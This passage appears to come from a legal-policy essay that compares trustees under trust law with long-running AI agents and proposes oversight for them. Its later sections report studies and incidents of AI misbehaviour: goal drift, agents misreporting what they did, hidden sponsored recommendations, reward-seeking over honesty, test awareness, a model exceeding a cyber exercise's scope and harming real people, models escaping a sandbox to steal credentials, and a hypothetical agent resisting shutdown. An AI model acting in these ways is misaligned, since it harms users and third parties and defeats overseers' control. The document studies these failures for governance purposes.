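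They also argue that, as time passes, claims about what a founder would have wanted become little more than guesses, and that even a known wish should not always prevail if it harms society. This puts the settlor in a weaker position than Sitkoff's 2004 theory of private trusts does. They justify the difference by noting that the public supports charities through tax exemptions and lets them last for ever. In return, a charity has to provide a public benefit, whereas Ada's family trust needs only to benefit her family.

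The attorney general also argued that the public at large was the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so the trustees should not harm the town. The trustees replied that a charity benefits the public by achieving its particular purpose. Their view is easier to apply. If any benefit to the public counted, trustees could defend almost any decision by finding someone it helped, and courts would have little to enforce.

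Workers' losses still matter when we ask whether the sale would have been good for society. The trial judge expected that a buyer who paid a high price would cut jobs to earn it back. If so, some of the shareholders' gain would have come from workers, and that part should not count as new wealth. Klick and Sitkoff calculate that the $850 million equals about $62,000 per employee. The lower figure of just under $700 million equals about $50,000 per employee. A fifty-year-old worker with few other prospects might well have valued a secure job at more than that.

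But refusing to sell did not secure those jobs. Wrigley had promised to keep the local factories open, and in 2007 the Hershey Company, still under the trust's control, announced 1,500 job cuts. Klick and Sitkoff add that selling the shares and giving the town the gain would have been a better way to help the town. The trust document would probably not have allowed such a gift, which is another reason to doubt that the town's prosperity was the trustees' responsibility.

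The children at the school did not need the extra money, because the trust's income had always exceeded the school's spending. Opponents cited this surplus in arguing against the sale. Klick and Sitkoff think it made it easier for the trustees to be lax and for the attorney general to intervene, since neither laxity nor intervention put any current pupil's place at risk. According to a biography of Hershey that they cite, the school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963.

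The Uniform Trust Code lets a court use cy pres when a charity's purpose has become wasteful or impossible. A court could then tell trustees with far too much money to spend it on something similar, such as schools for needy children in other towns. Klick and Sitkoff support this partly because trustees with more children to pay for would have more reason to care about a lost $850 million. Somebody would still have to bring the case, and the children who might attend those schools have no standing.

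## Do legal rules change what trustees do?

Sitkoff's theory assumes that trustees behave better because they may have to answer for their conduct. Klick and Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate the financial effect of one set of trustees' decisions, but Ada's family trust has no share price. Sitkoff thinks statistical research has flourished in company law largely because markets supply so many prices. Researchers who study trusts usually have to find a change in the law, or a difference between states, and see whether trustees act differently.

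Even if trustees clearly changed their behavior in response to a new rule, that would not show that the rule helped beneficiaries or respected settlors' wishes. A rule that made beneficiaries richer might do so by overriding what settlors wanted.

### When buying shares was risky for the trustee

After share prices collapsed in the South Sea Bubble of 1720, English judges settled on a list of proper investments for trustees, mainly government bonds and first mortgages. Many American states had similar lists. In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), a Massachusetts court instead told trustees to invest the way prudent people manage their own money, and most other states adopted this "prudent man rule" in the mid-twentieth century. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2017), in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk*, describe how judges then turned the standard back into something like a list by treating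 whole classes of investment as speculative.

Judges also looked at each investment separately. Suppose the bank put $50,000 of Ada's money into each of twenty companies, and one failed while the others did well. A court could make the bank repay the $50,000 even though the fund as a whole had grown. Judges' hindsight made liability more likely. In 1931 a New Jersey court blamed executors for keeping shares left by a man who died in August 1929, because everyone supposedly knew that a crash "was almost sure to occur."

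The American Law Institute replaced this approach in 1992 with the prudent investor rule, and a model act followed in 1994. Courts now judge the portfolio as a whole. The bank must choose a level of risk that suits the trust and keep the investments under review, and it must normally diversify. It can be liable for taking too little risk as well as too much.

### Comparing states before and after the change

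Trustees bought more shares in the 1990s, but so did many other people. To separate the effect of the new rule from that of the stock market boom, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff used differences in when states adopted the rule. Forty states had adopted it by 1997, and all had by 2006.

In a hypothetical example, one state adopts the rule in 1995 and another in 1999. Between 1994 and 1998, the share of trust money in stock rises from 50% to 60% in the first state and from 50% to 57% in the second. The boom affected both, so we attribute only the extra three percentage points to the rule. This assumes that the share would have risen equally in both states without the rule.

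Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2007), in *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?*, made this comparison using banks' reports to federal regulators from 1986 to 1997. After a state adopted the rule, its institutional trustees held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more stock, or $15,000 to $45,000 more in a trust the size of Ada's. The money came mostly from government bonds and other investments considered safe under the old law. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2010), in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Trust Asset Allocation*, attribute roughly 10% to 30% of the total increase in stockholdings over the period to the change in law. The rest may reflect the boom, or trustees everywhere following the 1992 restatement before their own legislatures acted.

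The 2017 study, which followed portfolios until 2008, found no sign that banks' stockholdings were rising before states changed the law. This makes it less likely that states did so because their banks were already buying shares. At banks with medium-sized trusts, stockholdings were about 1.4 percentage points higher in the year of the change, 4 points higher after three or four years, and 6 points higher after five or more. A gradual rise makes sense because selling old investments can trigger taxes and other costs. The study may somewhat understate the average effect, because states that changed the law early were still adjusting when they served as a comparison for later ones.

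These results help explain why trustees seem so cautious. Part of the caution evidently came from the law. If banks had avoided shares only because settlors chose cautious trustees, a change in liability would have made little difference.

That is good but limited evidence that the threat of liability affects trustees. The bank reports how much stock it holds, so a court can easily check. A bank might respond to rules about how it invests while still neglecting the account in ways that nobody can see.

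### Did the risk go to trusts that could bear it?

A large trust can usually keep paying its beneficiaries through a fall in the market, and its beneficiaries are more likely to have other money. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff therefore used each bank's average account size as a rough measure of how much risk its trusts could bear. Their estimates, which vary with the years covered and the other factors they allowed for, were as follows (account sizes are in 2010 dollars):

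| Bank's average trust account | Change in the share held in stock |
|---|---|
| Under about $164,000 (the lowest quarter) | −2.2 to +5.5 points, never statistically significant |
| About $164,000 to $945,000 | +2.4 to +5.0 points, always significant |
| Over about $945,000 (the top tenth) | +0.8 to +3.1 points, significant in one estimate |

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff conclude that the rule did not increase stockholdings at banks with small trusts, which should have been investing cautiously anyway. Their estimates alone do not establish this, because several estimates for the smallest accounts are as large as those for medium accounts but much less precise, so the true effects could be the same. But a simpler comparison of portfolios under the old and new rules supports their conclusion, since it shows almost no difference among banks with small accounts.

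The overall pattern is more reassuring than the estimates of change, because banks with larger trusts took more risk, as the rule intends. Banks in the lowest quarter by account size held 10% to 20% of trust money in stock, while those in the top tenth held 45% to 65%.

But a bank's average could look sensible even if the bank had put a widow's small trust into shares and a rich heir's into bonds. These figures also can't show whether small trusts went unchanged out of prudence or because nobody at the bank thought a $100,000 account was worth reviewing.

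### Did trustees keep watching the investments?

Professional trustees normally set a target for each account, such as half in shares and half in bonds. When shares rise, the trustee should rebalance the account by selling some to return to the target. Rebalancing is closer to the effort that beneficiaries cannot see, because somebody has to check the account or at least set up a system that does.

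Federal data recorded banks' holdings only at the end of each year, so the researchers had to infer changes during the year. Suppose an account starts with $50 in shares and $50 in bonds, and the market rises 50% by June. The bank now has $75 in shares and moves $12.50 into bonds, leaving $62.50 in each. If the market rises another 50% by December, the shares will be worth $93.75, up 87.5% for the year, while the market will have risen 125%. The shareholdings of a trustee who rebalances will therefore appear to lag behind a rising market.

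The data fit this pattern. In years when the market rose, the average trust account grew by about 0.68% for each 1% market gain before the reform, but only about 0.31% afterward, even though trusts held more stock. Holdings also followed the market's movement from January to September more closely after the reform, as we would expect if trustees sold later in the year after early gains.

Trustees do not seem to have bought more shares when the market fell, perhaps because they needed cash to pay beneficiaries. But the evidence is thin, because the market fell in only two of the years before almost every state had adopted the rule, 1990 and 1994, and both falls were small.

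Schanzenbach and Sitkoff acknowledge that trustees may also have bought a wider range of shares, which would weaken the connection with the index, but they show that this cannot explain all the results. Larger payments to beneficiaries in good years might explain some of the rest. Better monitoring is a plausible explanation, but nobody observed the trustees rebalancing.

### Were beneficiaries better off?

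A rise of 3.3 percentage points in stockholdings, the 2017 study's average estimate, would move about $33,000 of Ada's fund from bonds into stocks. If stocks returned four percentage points a year more than bonds, the fund would earn about $1,300 more a year on average. If stocks fell 40%, the fund would lose about $13,000 of the money it had moved.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much Ben and Cleo mind the risk. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff decline to say whether trustees reached the best mix, because experts disagree about how much risk is right. After the 2008 crash reduced reported trust assets by almost 25%, some scholars argued that the reform had encouraged recklessness and wanted to bring back lists of approved investments. The evidence on account size and rebalancing counts against recklessness, but it does not show that beneficiaries ended up with more money after fees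 or were better protected when they needed it.

### Do charity managers respond to reporting laws?

Charities publish much more about themselves than private trusts do. In *Constraining Managers without Owners*, Desai and Yetman (2006) counted each state's laws for supervising charities. They looked for eleven laws that helped officials detect misconduct, for example by requiring charities to register, file audited accounts or report large asset sales. They also looked for six that helped officials act on it, for example by letting directors sue a charity's officers. Tennessee had all eleven detection laws and Hawaii had none.

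Desai and Yetman compared these counts with the tax filings of 9,324 public charities from 1987 to 2000 and 10,242 private foundations from 1994 to 2000. (A private foundation gets its money from one person or a small group and makes grants to other charities.) They left out churches, schools and hospitals.

Two additional detection laws, the difference between a fairly lax state and a fairly strict one, went with:

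- about half a percent more of a public charity's spending going to charitable work, or roughly $5,000 for one that spends $1 million a year
- 37% lower odds that a public charity spent at least as much on fundraising as it received in donations, which would reduce the proportion doing so from about 6% to 4%
- foundation payouts about 8% higher relative to the legal minimum

Managers' pay was also a smaller share of public charities' spending in states with more laws for detecting misconduct. Laws that helped officials prosecute had no separate effect in most of the tests. This fits the example of the bank's secret purchase, in which a better chance of discovery makes the same penalty more effective. But the difference between the two kinds of law is less clear in other versions of the research. A 2005 draft of Desai and Yetman's *Constraining Managers without Owners* linked reporting requirements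 to lower pay, and linked limits on distributing a charity's money to charitable spending and foundation payouts. In the published version, Desai and Yetman (2015) give credit both to provisions for detecting misconduct and to provisions for punishing it.

Desai and Yetman's method is weaker than the one in the prudent investor studies because the laws in their data never change. They can compare Tennessee with Hawaii, but not Tennessee before and after a reform. As with the staffing of charity offices, a state's attitude to charities might explain both its laws and how its charities behave. To address this, they predicted each state's laws from its population, economic output and presidential vote, used the predictions in place of the actual laws, and found similar results. This check helps only if those characteristics affect charities solely through the law, which is doubtful, since managers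 in richer states may earn more whatever the law requires.

A narrower test is more persuasive. Officers tended to be paid more when their charity sold property, which could mean that some were taking part of the proceeds. The connection was weaker in states where charities had to report such sales to the attorney general. A general difference in attitudes between states would not easily explain this difference.

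Another difficulty is that managers fill in the tax forms. Desai and Yetman cite a 2004 study by Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, which found that managers adjust their accounts to appear more charitable to regulators. Stricter reporting might therefore improve the reported figures more than the charitable work itself.

Desai and Yetman also looked for benefits that do not depend on how managers label their spending. Charities in states with stronger laws saved more in good years and did more when the local economy shrank, which is when people are likely to need them most. This is the closest these studies come to showing a gain for beneficiaries, although Desai and Yetman call the measure speculative.

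### The money moving into perpetual trusts

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, used the same kind of bank data to study states that had allowed trusts to last forever by abolishing the Rule Against Perpetuities. A settlor can usually choose another state's law by appointing a trustee there. If settlors wanted perpetual trusts, trust business should have grown faster in the states that allowed them.

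*Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* reports that abolishing the rule against perpetuities brought a state, on average, an extra $6 billion in trust assets through 2003, at a time when the average state had about $19 billion. The average account also grew by about $200,000. Seventeen states abolished the rule during the period studied, which implies that about $100 billion moved. States that taxed the income of out-of-state trusts saw no observable increase.

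The figure is now old and covers only federally regulated banks. One of the researchers later noted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that it therefore understates the effect of perpetual trusts on current practice. But the researchers could not tell how much of the money was in perpetual trusts.

*Perpetuities or Taxes* (2006), a follow-up study, points to saving tax, rather than a wish to control families for centuries, as the motive for moving the money. In 1986 Congress enacted a tax on transfers that skip a generation, such as a gift in trust for grandchildren. Each person could exempt a certain amount, and a perpetual trust could keep the exempt money free of the tax for as long as the trust lasted. Before 1986, abolishing the rule against perpetuities had not increased a state's trust business, which suggests that the tax started the movement. The evidence is limited, though,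 because only three states had abolished the rule by then.

This evidence is about settlors and their lawyers, and does not show that trustees behave well. It does mean more trustees will eventually be carrying out the wishes of settlors who died long before the trustees were born. A settlor's motive for making a trust perpetual matters when a court considers changing its terms. If Ada had made her trust perpetual only to save tax, she might have been happy for her great-great-grandchildren to change almost everything else about it.

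### Why settlors' wishes are hard to measure

None of these studies tests whether trustees carry out settlors' wishes more faithfully. The federal data show how much each bank held in shares, bonds and other investments, but not the terms of any trust. If Ada had ordered the bank to hold only bonds and it bought shares anyway, the purchase would look like a normal response to the prudent investor rule.

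Banks reported only totals, and after 2008 the published figures no longer showed the mix of investments in personal trusts. The bank figures also omit trusts run by relatives, lawyers and many trust companies. At the end of 2015, South Dakota alone had 32 private family trust companies managing $61 billion that these figures do not include. Tax returns cover more kinds of trustee and show average fees of roughly $1,600 to $1,900 per return, but they do not show what the settlor asked the trustee to do for those fees.

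Court records contain more detail, but they are unrepresentative because they cover only disputed trusts. Most trust documents are private, though Ada's will would normally become public when a court approved it. A researcher could then read her instructions, but would still need the bank's accounts to see whether it had followed them.

Banks could let researchers examine a random sample of old accounts in confidence. The researchers could easily check whether a trustee still avoided oil shares ten or thirty years after the settlor's death, but they would find it much harder to judge whether the trustee was keeping Ben as comfortable as Ada had intended. They would also need to include closed accounts, because the federal data would show one account fewer whether the trust had ended when Ada intended or the bank had helped Ben and Cleo divide the fund against her wishes.

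## How far does an AI agent with old instructions resemble a trustee?

It is hard to find out whether a bank acting as trustee still avoids oil shares thirty years after the death of the settlor who told it to. Researchers can much more easily test whether an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts with limited human direction, still follows old instructions.

Suppose Ada had given an AI agent access to a brokerage account and told it to invest for growth, avoid oil companies and send Ben $2,000 a month. It could keep doing this as long as somebody paid for the computing and nobody switched it off. Much like the bank, it would have instructions that get older every year, plenty of discretion and possibly nobody to ask. But trust law controls the bank partly through things that software lacks, such as money to lose.

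### Four ways for a principal to be absent

If Ada has died, she cannot explain or withdraw her instructions. A human agent would have to stop on learning of her death, but the software may never receive notice of it, and will stop only if somebody designed it to. It might keep sending Ben $2,000 a month from an account that her will leaves to Cleo.

If a stroke has incapacitated the principal, the money is still hers and she may recover. Under a durable power of attorney, relatives could ask a court to review the agent's conduct, but that helps little if none of them knows the software is running.

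The principal could also be healthy but inattentive. Perhaps she set the agent up in March, found that it worked, and stopped reading its messages in May. She can withdraw its authority whenever she likes, but nothing reminds her to. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compares such agents to space junk, satellites that people put into orbit and forgot.

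The agent could also act too fast for her to keep up, even if she pays attention. If it takes 2,000 actions a day and she needs a minute to check each one, checking a day's actions would take her more than 33 hours. If 20 of those actions were mistakes and she checked 30 at random, she would have only about a 26% chance of seeing even one mistake. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to step in before the action is complete.

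| Ada is | Can she change the instructions? | Can the agent ask her? | Closest legal arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | No | No | A trust created by will |
| Incapacitated | Only if she recovers | No | A durable power of attorney |
| Inattentive | Yes, but she doesn't think of it | Yes, if a message gets her attention | A revocable trust whose settlor never reads the reports |
| Outpaced | Yes, but only after many actions | Yes, about a few of them | Ordinary agency overall, but more like a trust for most single decisions |

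One agent could go through all four situations on the same instructions. It might outpace Ada in its first week, lose her attention within a year, and still be running after her stroke and her death.

Legal agency fits these cases poorly because the principal's control is part of its definition. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, add that a human agent agrees to act under that control and software does not. An AI agent could not legally be a trustee either, because it cannot own property. The trust is still the better comparison because its safeguards do not require the principal to act. The written terms, the trustee's duties and records, and the beneficiaries' right to sue all continue after the principal dies.

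But the comparison can mislead while Ada is alive. Agency law expects an agent to work out what the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes to ask. If Ada is merely inattentive, the agent can easily ask her, and her latest instruction should prevail. An agent that treated her March message like a will would be resisting the one person entitled to change it.

### How much may the agent decide?

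Kolt discusses an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months with a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, what deals to make, and how far the agent may go in marketing to customers. Ada's instruction to "invest for growth" has similar gaps.

Agency law fills such gaps with implied authority, which lets an agent do whatever they reasonably understand the task to require. In an example from Riedl and Desai, you tell an agent to spend up to $100 to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. The agent can reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 one that has been unreliable lately. If they spend $150, they may have to cover the extra $50 themselves.

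It can be hard to say what is reasonable when circumstances change. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. A buyer might accept even that absurd-sounding price after an outbreak of bird flu, if the alternative were no eggs. Ada's agent would face more of these questions every year. For example, an oil company might move most of its business into wind farms, and she never said whether it would still count as an oil company.

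If Ada were able to, she could ask the agent what it had been doing. But in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues doubt that AI agents can report reliably on themselves. They describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted some names from its memory. It had removed them from a permanent file, but they were still in the text of the current session. They also cite a finding that the amount of text a model processes on the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs, so an agent cannot predict what the work will cost.

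When a trustee gives a false account, the cause is usually dishonesty or carelessness, and the threat of liability discourages both. An AI agent's report may be false for some other reason, so punishing false reports would do little to make them rarer.

Kolt similarly argues that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, whereas human agents often cause it through disloyalty. If so, the duty of prudence matters more for an AI agent than for a dishonest bank. But courts judge a bank's prudence by comparing it with other professional trustees, and Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no professional standard. A judge could use benchmark scores to rank models, but not to determine what a careful agent would have done.

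That objection should weaken as courts and insurers see more cases. Better models will also correct some of the failures that Cheong and colleagues list, such as missed instructions and inconsistent results. But their points about who controls the agent and what it has to lose do not depend on how capable the model is.

Outsiders also need to know who is behind an agent. Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have neglected this, because their usual model of an agent includes only the agent and its user. A seller who deals with Ada's bank has a contract with the bank itself. But if the seller takes an order from Ada's AI agent a month after her death, nobody may have had authority to place it.

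### An agent with nothing to lose

The threat of paying $50,000 could deter the bank from a secret purchase that would gain it $20,000. An AI agent neither keeps the $20,000 nor pays the $50,000, so a larger payment would not change its behavior. Cheong and colleagues say that liability cannot deter an AI agent because it has no assets, reputation or freedom at stake.

A developer could try to train an agent to value money of its own. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Ada's agent, for example, would have a reason to take money from her account. An agent trained to value its own freedom might resist being shut down, which would weaken one of the few remedies that work on software.

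Liability can still influence the companies behind the agent. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller.

Suppose the deal pays the company $10 a sale, and one buyer in a hundred discovers the cheaper offer and can prove what happened. To remove its expected profit, the company would have to pay that buyer:

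$10 ÷ 0.01 = $1,000

But the buyer lost only $25, and hardly anyone would sue for that. Proof is also difficult. Cheong and colleagues note that one company may train the model, another host it and a third build the agent around it, and few leave traceable evidence of what they contributed. If only one buyer in a thousand could prove the case, the payment would have to be $10,000.

Drift is different because it can happen without anyone profiting from it. If Ada's agent gradually starts buying oil shares, the company may have gained only what it saved by testing the agent less. Liability could deter the company from testing too little, as it deters a bank from skipping its yearly review, provided a court can tell how much testing would have been enough.

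### The developer as another principal

Sitkoff gives a trustee two principals and ranks the settlor above the beneficiaries. An AI agent's developer does not fit into that order. The developer shapes the model before Ada writes her instructions and may be able to alter it after she dies. Kolt observes that AI agents might not be self-serving, but that they do not show users the single-minded loyalty the law expects of a human agent, because profit-making companies build the most advanced ones.

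There is some evidence that this matters in practice. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 test of 23 language models that made commercial recommendations. Most of them recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship, which they could do by leaving things out rather than telling explicit lies. The user in the $450 example likewise may never learn that the $425 offer existed.

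A developer can set some limits on an agent without being disloyal to the user. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent with undivided loyalty to one person could be dangerous, because it would ignore safety rules to serve that person. Trust law also has limits that a settlor cannot remove, such as the duty to act in good faith. A rule that stops Ada's agent from committing fraud on her behalf therefore doesn't weaken the comparison with a trustee, but a hidden preference for the developer's own investment funds would, because a trustee with that conflict would need permission.

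### Logs, copies and retraining

When the fund lost 8%, Ben could not tell whether anyone at the bank had looked at the account. A full log of an AI agent's actions could show which documents it opened and when it placed each order, so people could check much of what would otherwise be hidden action.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Nobody could read every log, so developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. Kolt sees promise in this but points out that the monitoring model can have the same faults as the model it checks.

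Written reasoning can mislead much as a bank's minutes can. Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasons can leave out what determined its answer. The problem also seems to be growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

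Unlike a human trustee, an AI agent can be copied for testing. Ada, or somebody acting for her, could put a copy through a thousand simulated requests from Ben. If it gave in thirty times, its failure rate would be 3%. Over forty real requests, assuming that each carried the same independent risk, the agent would have about a 70% chance of giving in at least once. Nobody could calculate this for a bank, because Ada could not hire the same bank a thousand times to see how often it gave in.

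The drawback is that copies of a model share the same faults. A bank that misreads a clause about oil companies harms its own customers, but other banks may read the clause correctly. If a widely used model misreads it, every account that relies on the model may be mismanaged at the same time.

A developer can also retrain a model that has behaved badly, whereas a court can do little with a bad trustee except make it pay or replace it. But the developer decides whether to retrain, and after Ada's death perhaps nobody would check whether the new version interpreted her instructions as the old one did. Trusts have a milder form of this problem when the settlor's bank merges with another and the people she knew there leave.

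### Do AI agents keep to their instructions?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) ran a test that closely resembles Ada's ban on oil companies. They had language models run a simulated investment fund and told them either to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they held or to maximize profit. The models had to choose between shares that served one goal and shares that served the other. In the main test, which covered thirty quarters, they read news of more successful rivals and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders. No message contained a direct instruction to change the goal.

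The drift score compares the proportion of its budget that a model invested in suitable shares with and without this pressure. If the proportion fell from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 runs, each with different random details. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when simply told to maximize profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when simply told to minimize emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the model's only goal reduced drift significantly in every case, so clear drafting apparently helps with software as it does with banks.

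Those models are now old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test and found that every newer model kept to the profit goal for all thirty quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o-mini, which was also in the original study, drifted.

After GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its original goal in managing a fund, Menon and colleagues had each newer model take over with access to the full history. Two models that had passed the first test, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued the drift and made it worse. Versions that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

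Trusts have a similar problem when a new trustee takes over and assumes that everything the last one did was right. A long-running AI agent may go through such handovers often, because new models replace old ones and each session may begin with notes from the last.

The failures were often partial. In a harder version, the instructions called for 32 steps of reducing emissions, followed by a return to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund until ten steps after the change, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable shares the fund already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. Somebody who checked only the latest purchases would have thought the other funds were following their instructions again.

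Menon and colleagues also found the opposite fault. After fifteen steps with one model in charge, they changed the goal in its instructions from profit to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. If Ada were alive and changed her mind, an agent like that would keep following her old instructions.

These results are good evidence that a misleading history can pull an agent off course, but they cover only part of the temporal agency problem. The simulation covered thirty quarters, or seven and a half years, but no laws or word meanings changed in that time, and each test had one right answer. Menon and colleagues ran each test ten times, and their models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

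A drift score also counts every departure from the instructions as a failure. In a second setting, Menon and colleagues told models running a simulated emergency room to put insured patients first, while deaths and messages from administrators pushed them toward treating the sickest first. A model that switched to treating the sickest first got a bad score, although most people would probably want it to switch. An agent that held only government bonds while inflation ruined Ben would score perfectly. We would need a different test to find out whether an agent can recognize when Ada would have wanted it to stop and ask someone.

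### Whose approval does training teach a model to seek?

Sitkoff's account of fiduciary duty assumes that a trustee behaves well because a court may later judge its conduct. Reinforcement learning can produce something similar in an AI model. An automated grader scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

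Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model acts on what its grader rewards or on what its developer prefers. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. They used early and late versions from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

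| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials. The gap between the figures for the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so late in training the choice depended heavily on what the model believed about its grader. Developers normally add safety training before releasing a model, so these figures do not show how often a released model would break a promise.

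Højmark and colleagues argue that this tendency is most likely to cause trouble when oversight is absent or flawed. Without a grader, nothing ties the model's behavior to what the developers intended. A trustee who behaves well only for fear of being sued is also dangerous when the beneficiaries don't know the trust exists, but we can at least guess that the trustee will want money, whereas the model's behavior is harder to predict.

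A flawed grader could bring back the conflict between Ada and her family. Suppose Ben rated the agent's work every month after Ada's death. An agent that sought high ratings might find reasons to send him more money, much as a bank might look for loopholes in her instructions if he could dismiss it.

### Can we rely on the tests?

A thousand simulated requests from Ben would be good evidence only if the agent behaved the same way with the real Ben. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The model may have considered the possibility without believing it or acting on it, so this figure alone does not show that the results were wrong.

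Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring an effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) explains that the company used tools that read a model's internal activity to score transcripts of its behavior in tests. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the score indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed. The model might have been more careful than usual, or less careful on the assumption that nobody could get hurt.

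An incident during AISI's testing in July 2026 suggests that the second possibility is real. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

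Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated. So if Ada's agent gave in to a simulated Ben, she would have a good reason not to use it. If it refused him, she would learn less, since it might have refused only because it suspected a test.

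## What oversight would trust law suggest for long-running AI agents?

Since tests cannot show for certain how an agent will behave later, somebody also has to supervise it while it works. A small scholarship is an example of how trust law might arrange that supervision when the principal will be absent.

In 2026 Nora, a retired chemistry teacher, sets aside $200,000, which earns about $8,000 a year. She instructs an AI agent to pay the $8,000 each July to the student with the top score in a regional chemistry exam. Nora dies in 2028. In 2031 the exam board abolishes the exam.

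If Nora had given the agent the password to her savings account, the agent should have stopped paying when she died. So suppose she created a charitable trust, with the company that runs the agent as trustee. The trust document also names Omar, a former colleague, as overseer, a role much like Grace's as trust protector.

### What should the agent do in 2031?

The agent could easily get this wrong. If the board's website still shows the 2030 results, the agent might pay the 2030 winner again. It might choose another exam on its own. Or it might find no winner, pay nobody, and let the money pile up for years without telling anyone.

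The agent should keep the $8,000 in the account, leave the rest invested, and promptly write to the company, Omar, the schools that entered students, and the state attorney general. The company is legally responsible as trustee, Omar may remember what Nora wanted, and teachers at the schools may know what is replacing the exam. The message should include the board's announcement, the bank balance, and some possible replacements, and should say that no payment will go out until someone with authority replies.

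The right replacement depends on why Nora chose this exam. If she wanted to reward talent in chemistry, a national exam would do. If she wanted to help students from nearby schools, it would be better to let local teachers pick someone, because the winner of a national exam might live far away. The agent could make a reasonable guess about her reason, but Omar might know it.

If the agent's guess has an 80% chance of matching what Nora would have wanted, acting on it would misdirect an average of $1,600 a year. If consulting Omar costs $600 of his time and raises the chance to 90%, it saves $800 a year and pays for itself in nine months.

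Nora could have given Omar the power to approve a replacement exam. If she did not, the company would have to ask a court to apply cy pres. The agent should not approve its own proposal, and neither should the company, which earns a fee for as long as the scholarship lasts.

Stopping payments should be easier than changing them, because a mistaken change sends $8,000 to the wrong person every year until somebody notices. A mistaken stop delays one student's $8,000, which is serious if fees are due in September, but the agent can still pay it later. Either Omar or the company should therefore be able to stop payments alone, and the attorney general can ask a court to do so.

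The agent can handle smaller changes without permission. If the board renames the exam or moves it from May to June, the agent should carry on and mention the change in its next report. A workable test is whether the same student would still get the money. If the board merged the exam with a physics exam, the winner might well be someone else, so the agent should stop and ask.

### A separate account and its own credentials

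For Nora's scholarship, the trustee's duty to keep trust property separate means keeping the money in its own bank account. The agent's login should let it make one payment of up to $8,000 a year but not raise that limit.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, recommends giving agents short-lived credentials that cover only a particular task. A bank could then check who the user is, which company runs the agent, and what the agent is allowed to do. At present, according to the brief, an agent uses the credentials its user shared with it, so it looks like the user. Nora's bank might think that she was still making the payments three years after her death.

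A capable agent may get around such limits. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe how OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026, stole credentials and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bank should therefore enforce the payment limit itself, on systems the agent cannot reach.

### Reports to people who might object

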